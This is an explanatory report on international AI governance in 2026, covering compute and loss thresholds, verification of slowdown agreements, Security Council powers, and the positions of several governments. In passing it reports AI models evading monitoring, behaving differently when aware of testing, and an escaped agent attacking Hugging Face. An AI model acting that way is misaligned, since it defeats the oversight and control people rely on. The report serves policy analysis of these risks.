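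The convention already bans biological weapons developed with AI, so a new agreement would have to add to the ban. It could require each government to make its AI developers test for biological risks, maintain safeguards and report serious attempts at misuse.

Other countries could check compliance with some of those duties. Their evaluators could try to get forbidden help from a public model, and inspectors could compare a developer's test records with the model it released. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar example rule that would require developers to test how much a frontier model increases access to weapons of mass destruction before they deploy it widely. These checks would be easier than inspecting every biology laboratory because there are far fewer frontier developers than laboratories. For an open-weight model, the checks would have to happen before publication.

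A government's secret use of a model would remain almost impossible to verify. Asking a finished model for help takes very little computing, so chip accounting would not detect it. Even a perfect test of the public version would reveal little about a private version without safeguards. The AI agreement would share this weakness with the convention.

The agreement would therefore do more to stop terrorists and other private groups than to stop states. It could still be worth having, because hardly any government gains when a stranger gets help with a pathogen, so governments have less reason to cheat. Governments may not need a new treaty for this. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that efforts to strengthen the existing convention must cover risks that AI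 makes possible.

### What a coordinated slowdown would need

Governments and companies would have much more reason to cheat on an agreement to slow AI development, because whoever kept going could gain a lead. In June 2026, Anthropic set out what such an agreement would need in *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company's research institute. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Anthropic had not reached that point, but by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase.

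Favaro and Clark thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. A credible agreement would have to get laboratories in several countries to stop together, let them verify each other's compliance, and keep anyone from using the pause to get ahead in secret. The parties would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

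Favaro and Clark wrote that even detecting a violation, a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. One reason is that the chips and electricity used to train AI have many other purposes.

Their example of successful verification was the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited missile sites. Any remaining missile of a banned type was itself a violation, so the inspectors mostly had to look for physical objects. A data centre, by contrast, can start violating a slowdown agreement without any change to its hardware.

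The treaty also shows that detecting a violation isn't enough to save an agreement. The United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement would need a way to handle such disputes quickly, because a few months could matter much more for AI than they did for missiles.

One company can slow down without any of this, but Favaro and Clark thought that would achieve much less and would mainly change which company was in front. Anthropic tried a small version in November, when Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, 机器之心 reported. The METR staff working inside Anthropic might be able to confirm that the run had not started, but they could not tell Anthropic whether a laboratory in another country had started one.

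### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

A slowdown agreement also has to define what it limits. The usual candidate is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and others can check it against chip records. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to help define a frontier model. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

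Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same capability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold. At the sixfold rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ operations after *t* years.

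| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold improvement | Operations needed, threefold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

If a government set a limit of 10²⁶ because it feared a particular capability, a year later that limit would allow up to six times the computing needed to reach it. Cutting the limit to 10²⁵ would help for only about 15 months at the faster rate, or 25 months at the slower one. After that, developers could again reach the capability without crossing the limit.

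Verification gets harder at the same time. At the speeds in the earlier example, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. After a year of sixfold improvement, they could reach the same capability in about 48 days, and after two years in about eight days. Verifiers would have to watch ever smaller facilities, eventually ones too small for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites should hold up better.

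By the end of 2026, the 10²⁶-operation threshold already did not cover much of the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he believed it trained its models more efficiently.

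In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that "most" still allows Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is true, but a limit meant to mark the frontier has a problem if it covers only the largest frontier models. Kaplan also thought that a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run.

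Kaplan still called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments and for producing training data as well as for the final run. An agreement could therefore limit the share of a company's computing used to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide up their computing and that an independent auditor check the figures. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year, which they say would probably not be enough time. The auditor would also have to judge the purpose of each experiment, which is difficult because research that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too.

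### Limits on capability instead of compute

Kaplan disclosed the compute figures while responding to a different proposal. In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had suggested that developers promise not to cross set limits on pretraining loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that companies needed shared measures but argued that loss should not be the only one.

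Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts, and is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. Lower is better. If the model gave the right piece a 25% chance every time, its loss would be about 1.39. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this example the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely options.

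Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit accounts for better algorithms, because loss measures how well the model learned from its training. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considered loss a much better measure than compute alone for that reason. Developers can also measure loss before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and work as an assistant.

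That early measurement is also its main weakness. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
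| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. A low loss suggests that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a model with a higher loss could still be much more capable.

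Kaplan had two further objections, 机器之心 reports. He argued that a company suffers almost no commercial harm if its model's loss looks worse than it should, whereas to get a low capability score it must either offer a worse product or lie. He also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the one most aware of being tested.

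A capability index avoids the problem with o3 because it measures the finished model. To build such an index, Ho and colleagues estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together on a single scale, which lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Researchers can add harder benchmarks as the old ones become too easy. For example, a limit of 180 on Anthropic's index would have allowed Fable 5.2 but not the company's strongest internal model, regardless of how much computing power either had used.

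Developers learn a model's score only after they have built it, so a capability limit can restrict what they do with the model but can't reliably stop them from making it. A general score can also miss a narrow danger, since a model with an average overall score might be unusually good at biology. The agreement on biological weapons would therefore need its own tests.

Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Amodei had also proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, which would give evaluators time for these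 checks.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms while even a well-measured limit kept companies from using them in new models. If someone stole those discoveries, or a company broke the limit, progress could suddenly jump. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay gives safety researchers more time.

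A third party can measure loss or capability only for models it knows about. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could make such measurements work between those two companies fairly soon. The United States and China would also have to trust each other's counts of chips and data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two governments would check each other's enforcement.

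## Which international body could set the rules

Two governments must agree on rules before they can check each other's enforcement, and they need a forum for reaching that agreement. The Security Council, where Amodei and Altman made their requests, has more legal power than any other candidate, but any of its five permanent members can veto the use of that power.

### The Security Council's legal powers

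The Council's power comes mainly from three articles of the UN Charter. Under Article 25, all member states agree to carry out its decisions. They have no such duty to follow its recommendations, so diplomats argue hard over whether a paragraph begins with "decides", which creates a duty, or a weaker verb such as "encourages". Under Article 39, the Council can determine that something is a threat to the peace. It can then use Article 41 to order measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade or communications.

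To make AI rules this way, the Council would first have to find a threat to the peace, such as the spread of models that can help design a pathogen. The Charter doesn't define such a threat, and the Council has interpreted the term broadly. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although the outbreak involved no armed attack. After such a finding, the Council could oblige every state to make its AI developers test their models, report serious incidents or admit inspectors. It could also create the inspectorate itself, as it did in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. A government that refused could face sanctions. As with a treaty, the rules would normally bind companies only through national law.

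A Security Council resolution would still need nine votes and no veto. In June 2025, the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza that the other 14 members had voted for. The resolution failed because the UN Charter has no procedure for overriding a veto.

By long practice, though, a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, which can pass with nine votes in favour and six abstentions. The United States and China could therefore let AI rules pass without voting for them. Neither has much reason to do so if the rules restrain its own companies, since abstaining would not exempt it from them. Either country could still veto sanctions against itself if it broke the rules.

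### Resolution 1540 as a precedent

The nearest precedent is Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. US President George W. Bush called for such a resolution in September 2003. Early in 2004, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to running a nuclear smuggling network, and that April the Council adopted the resolution unanimously. It requires every state to deny support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, enforce laws against such attempts, and control related materials through measures such as secure storage and export checks. These duties applied immediately, even to states that had never joined a treaty on these weapons.

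The resolution already covers part of what Amodei wants. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen is still trying to develop a biological weapon, and every state should already have a law against that. But the resolution leaves a gap for the developers who supply the models. The Council could require states to make developers safeguard any model above an agreed capability threshold, much as laboratories have to lock up dangerous pathogens. This is probably the easiest binding AI rule for the Council to pass, because no permanent member wants terrorists to have that kind of help.

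A resolution on loss of control would be much harder to model on Resolution 1540. The permanent members, all nuclear powers, gave up nothing in 2004 because the resolution did not restrict states' own arsenals. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone acting without the lawful authority of any state. A frontier company working with its government's permission might fall outside that definition, so copying the wording could exempt the developers whose models caused the accidents in the summer of 2026.

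The drafters in 2004 could also rely on existing treaties that defined chemical and biological weapons, but governments have no agreed definition of a dangerous AI model. A law against losing control of AI also has to specify how careful a developer must be, rather than forbid a deliberate act as a law against making weapons does.

Even for weapons, Resolution 1540 has worked slowly. Its committee reads governments' reports and helps arrange assistance, but it has no inspectors and can't punish anyone. More than 20 years after the resolution was adopted, many states still have gaps in their laws. Several governments also objected at the time that 15 countries were legislating for all the others. Governments would raise that objection more forcefully against a resolution on AI, because most countries want to use the technology.

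### The other candidates

| Body | Members | Power to bind | Access to models | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 15 states, deciding for 193 | Strong, but subject to a veto | None now, though it could create inspectors | Weeks or months if the permanent members agree |
| Treaty agency, like the IAEA | About 180 states | Binds states that accept its inspections | Potentially the best, if the treaty grants it | Years |
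| Standards body, like the International Civil Aviation Organization | 193 states | States must comply or declare a difference | Indirect, through national regulators | Years to found, then about two years per standard |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None | Whatever companies publish or offer | Months |
| US-led club | States that the United States accepts | Whatever members agree to, plus the threat of exclusion | Good for American models, poor for Chinese ones | Months |
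| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | None | None | One leaders' summit a year |

The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, want a new global system for AI modelled on the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The model is attractive because it includes inspections. Nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have promised under the treaty not to build them, and the IAEA checks that they keep the promise. But the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily, at sites they choose. An AI agency built the same way would inspect every country except the United States and China, where inspections would be most useful.

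The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has a less ambitious method that might suit AI better. Its governing council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, so no single country has a veto. A state that can't or won't comply has to tell ICAO how its rules differ, so that other states at least know. ICAO audits national regulators but can't ground an airline. Much of the pressure to comply comes from other member states. The United States, for example, stops airlines from adding American routes if their home regulator falls short of ICAO standards.

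In November, French President Emmanuel Macron suggested something similar for AI, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris declaration before selling in a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report. A large enough group of customers could impose this requirement without the consent of the developers' own governments. The requirement would have much less effect on models that a company doesn't sell.

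The UN's scientific panel could supply evidence to any of these bodies, but it has chosen not to make or suggest rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in its first report because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The panel's mandate lasts three years, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in May 2027, so neither is yet permanent.

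Pax Silica is the closest thing to the US-led forum that the executives proposed earlier in the year. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, and it had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Its founding declaration isn't binding. At its June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Washington would therefore have to give the group a new purpose before it could set safety rules.

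A US-led group would start with better access to AI models, since the US government already has agreements to evaluate those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. China is building its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. If both groups wrote safety standards, the two leading AI powers could end up following different ones.

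The G20 includes both of those powers, along with India, Russia and most other large economies. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its leaders decide by consensus, but it has produced rules before. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate national regulators and endorsed the stricter bank capital standards known as Basel III, which countries then wrote into their own laws. However, those leaders were frightened by a crisis that had already cost their countries a great deal of money. They also had experienced bank regulators to do the work, and few countries have comparable regulators for frontier AI.

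How quickly a body can act may matter as much as its legal power. The UN panel's first report estimated that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At those rates, capacity would grow two- to threefold in the roughly seven months between Bush's speech and the vote on Resolution 1540. It would grow between about 80 and 2,000 times in the roughly 44 months between President Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA in December 1953 and its founding in July 1957. These projections are not reliable forecasts, but a treaty that names particular abilities could easily be out of date before it takes effect. The negotiators would do better to agree on who may update the thresholds, and how.

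### A small club or every country

The case for a small group of countries setting the rules is strongest for rules about who may build the most powerful models. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. An agreement between the two would cover about 90% of that computing power.

Each extra member adds little coverage but gives one more government the chance to hold up the talks. If decisions need consensus and each member has an independent 1% chance of objecting to a given proposal, a group of ten would approve it about 90% of the time, compared with about 14% for a group of 193. A small group can also share secrets more safely.

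A small group can include rivals. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven countries that exported nuclear technology began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. The Soviet Union was one of them, despite the Cold War. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including China. A US-led AI group without China would have less friction and good control over chips, but it would leave out the second-largest developer. That would make it weaker than a small group that includes both countries, as long as the two can reach some agreement.

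Defenders of universal membership often argue, with reason, that it is fairer. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley complained that small states often get no say in the rules that affect them. Countries that had no part in writing a rule may also enforce it half-heartedly, or suspect that it is meant to hold them back.

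The best argument for including every country is safety. The UN panel found that AI models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A club of developers that tests mostly in English and Chinese might not notice when a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language. Misuse can also start anywhere, and the countries least able to respond to an attack may not report it. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that high-income countries have 500 cybersecurity incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

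A universal body can easily drift away from safety, though. In the consultations before the first Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Building capacity is a reasonable priority for a country with little computing power, but limits on frontier models could become a bargaining chip in talks about money and access to technology.

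The nuclear and aviation agencies combine the two approaches. Almost every country belongs to them, but the IAEA reserves board seats for the members most advanced in atomic technology, and ICAO reserves council seats for the states most important to air transport. An AI agency could similarly give the leading developers' governments permanent seats but no veto. The United States and China might still refuse to join, which would leave the agency with incident reports from its members but no access to most frontier laboratories.

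### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their declaration on 21 September 2026, two days before the Council meeting. The text, in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
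- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

That institution would set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Setting standards resembles ICAO's job. Enabling verification is a milder role than the IAEA's, because the institution could approve methods or train inspectors without inspecting anyone itself. Bringing states together at a threshold has no close counterpart in the other bodies. It could help with the problem of speed, since governments would have agreed in advance on when to meet, though they would still have to decide what to do.

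The first request has a gap because companies can promise to test their models but only governments can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not commit to passing such a law. Tests before deployment would also miss accidents like those of the summer. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown. Støre came closer to asking for one in his own remarks, saying that development of the most advanced models must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control, according to the President of Finland's *Tekoälyn nopea kehitys vaatii kansainvälistä yhteistyötä* (2026).

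Reports give different numbers of signatories because leaders kept joining:

| Date | Countries, in addition to the European Commission |
|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 |
| 22 September | 21 |
| 25 September | 26 |
| 20 November | 32 |

The first signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September. France joined the next day, when the Council met. The United States and China had still not signed by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language article. The article adds that the Commission president's signature does not commit every EU country and that the text isn't binding.

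The Call for Control creates no duties, and its most important request is for governments to consider founding a forum. Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan signed it a few months after joining Pax Silica, so governments evidently don't think they must choose between working with Washington on AI supply and asking for international oversight. But the signatories have little direct control over frontier development. They matter more as customers, as hosts of data centres and, in the Dutch case, as the home of ASML.

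### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados convened the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, with Guterres and Mottley as hosts. The organisers had expected about 150 people, in person and online, but more than 250 representatives of governments, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, Xinhua's Chinese service reported. The expected guests included ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The agenda did not cover military uses of AI.

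At the summit, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, which he wanted member states to develop within a year. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't yet implement these measures. Gill had lowered expectations beforehand. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, describing the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Governments may therefore have no legal duty to follow the framework, even if they agree on all of it.

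The organisers had not planned a negotiated text. The summit did issue a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of the processors that run AI, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, saw such support as a sign that the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

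That reading is a little generous, since Xinhua describes the document mainly as an appeal for investment. More testing capacity would make the world safer, because a country that can test a model doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. But a regional pool of processors would not restrain a company in California or Hangzhou.

Mottley's own proposals were stronger. When asked, she agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of the sale. Barbados could write that into a contract without waiting for an international body, although a country of fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power unless other countries ask for the same thing. The switch would stop a model that people in Barbados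 were using, but not an escaped agent attacking the country from servers abroad, which is closer to what happened to Hugging Face.

The one-day forum in Bridgetown produced a statement. Whether anything more lasting follows depends partly on who takes up the framework after Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain had not signed the Call for Control when it appeared, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham already had a plan of his own. In September he said that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker a global AI agreement, with Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

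- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails overlap closely with what Amodei and Altman asked of the Council. The main omission is Amodei's request for ways to verify governments' commitments, since the independent experts would check only developers. This omission makes the compact easier to sign, but it leaves the United States and China without the assurance each would need before restraining its own companies.

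Burnham promised other countries access to the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Much of Burnham's alarm came from the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that it warned him in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

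Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign the compact at their summit in November 2027, though he acknowledged the world could not wait that long to act. The British could speed this up by getting ministers or safety institutes to adopt the technical standards first and having the leaders endorse them later.

They also have to decide how much to concede for an American signature. The United States opposes global AI regulation, and a text weak enough for Washington to sign might add little to what the companies already promise. They could instead go ahead without the United States, as leaders at the 2025 Johannesburg summit did when they issued a declaration despite an American boycott. But an AI compact without the country that has three-quarters of the largest computers would have much the same weakness as the Call for Control.

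The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. If the leaders sign it, it will be a political statement from an existing forum, and it will create duties only where governments write it into law. Burnham's government will seek the international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law in Britain, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could spare companies British rules that conflict with the international ones. It also means Burnham will ask other leaders to promise prompt incident reports from AI developers before Britain has a dedicated law requiring them. The cybersecurity bill his government plans to pass would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but it is aimed at essential services, data centres and IT providers.

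## How the United States, China and other governments answered

Burnham's compact needs American and Chinese signatures, but both governments had already told the Council on 23 September what they would resist. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, opposed any new global structure for AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, wanted the UN to lead but objected to groups that exclude his country. Neither argued that people could safely give up control of AI, but they disagreed about what governments owe one another because of that danger.

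### The American argument

The day before the Council met, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). ABC News reported that he expected AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and said the United States led China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He also promised to be very careful. Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, interpreted the speech mainly as a pledge to keep competing for undisputed leadership in AI.

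Kratsios told the Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure. He said governments should build their own expertise and institutions and cooperate by sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. He offered allies and partners a share of the benefits. He accepted international dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation.

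The position was at least a year old. Kratsios had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Council's debate in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he said this was because AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also recalled that Vice President JD Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. The accidents of summer 2026 made that harder, so in New York Kratsios addressed the worry about control but disputed the proposed remedy.

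The American case is that AI will bring enormous gains, that a pause would give up some of them, and that an international regulator would be remote and slower to reach companies than national authorities. On this view, each government should oversee its own companies, and the United States should keep its lead in AI.

The point about reach is sound, because the summer's worst accidents involved American companies that American law could govern. But Kratsios argued against a pause and a new governing structure, and Amodei and Altman requested neither. Common tests and a shared form for incident reports could easily count as best practices. Of the nine requests, only the one to verify governments' commitments clearly goes beyond what he was willing to discuss.

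His advice also works poorly for most of the countries he was addressing. Even if Australia hired the best evaluators, it would still have no right to test an unreleased OpenAI model, or to be told that one had entered its health database. Britain has followed the advice more thoroughly than almost any other country by building its AI Security Institute, and the institute's warnings helped persuade Burnham that national action was not enough.

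### What the administration did at home

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under it, officials use a classified process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", and developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly says that it creates no compulsory licence or permit. It also never mentions testing, as Tanner and colleagues point out, and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying which models are covered. The Treasury and two security agencies take the lead, while the standards agency, which houses the government's own AI evaluators, is only consulted.

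Three days later, Trump signed a national security memorandum that tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October article on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the voluntary framework had become a licensing system in practice.

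An American official could defend all this as consistent. Kratsios told governments to rely on their own institutions, and in June the United States did so, acting within days and without asking anyone abroad. The episode is also some evidence for his view that national authorities act faster than international ones.

Trump promised the General Assembly that he would encourage AI, "not rein it in". That is hard to reconcile with his administration keeping two frontier models off the market for 19 days. Whatever its reasons, the administration plainly thought that some worries justify a constraint, so it disagrees with the rest of the world about who may impose one.

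The June order also weakens the offer to allies. It cut off all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, so a hospital in Canada or a bank in Japan that had built its systems on those models would have lost access to them. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, claimed in the headline of his commentary that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

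Sharing best practices has a similar problem, because other governments can't copy practices that are kept secret. The process for choosing covered models is classified, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to the technology news site The Information.

Neither measure was designed for accidents inside a laboratory, such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face just over a week after Anthropic's models returned to the market.

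### China's position

Accounts that report only one half of Fu's speech make China sound either much more supportive of regulation or much more hostile to it than the whole speech does.

Half of his remarks supported stronger safeguards. He said governments should keep improving their regulations, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with risks from AI itself and from its use. He wanted firm action against terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs that misuse AI. On military uses, he asked countries to avoid miscalculation and an arms race and to ensure that people always make the final decision. He also hoped to see a global framework with broad consensus soon, according to Xinhua's Chinese service.

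In the other half he attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology, which he said force countries to take sides. ABC News translates the phrase as an "us-vs.-them clique" and adds that he accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He said every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. His description fits Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, as well as the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in June and the US-led forum that Altman proposed in July.

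Fu gave a safety argument for this as well as a commercial one. He said rival blocs would split technical standards and make systems incompatible, which would eventually endanger everyone. He is right that two blocs with different tests would struggle to compare their results. But China also has a direct interest in making this argument, because the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. Fu's speech suggests that Beijing would treat the chip controls as part of any such negotiation.

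China wants rules made at the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council and can look for allies among developing countries, and it opposes rules made by groups whose members Washington picks. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Fu had already presented the UN as the platform for consultations on AI at the end of July, according to China Daily (2026). At another Security Council debate on 24 November, he again called the UN the main channel and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). His consistency suggests that this is settled policy.

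China doesn't rely on the UN alone. In the same September speech, Fu promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which he called the first intergovernmental body for AI, and invited more countries to join. He can say that it is open to anyone, unlike the American groups. But China would still have the advantages of being its host and founder, much as the United States would have had in the forum Altman wanted.

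Open-source AI is China's preferred way to spread the technology. A country that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it even if relations with Beijing sour, which is a strong selling point against American models after what happened in June. But open release is hard to reconcile with Fu's demand for action against terrorists, who can download the same model and remove its safeguards. In his reported remarks, Fu did not resolve this conflict or call for inspectors, a limit on capabilities or a slowdown.

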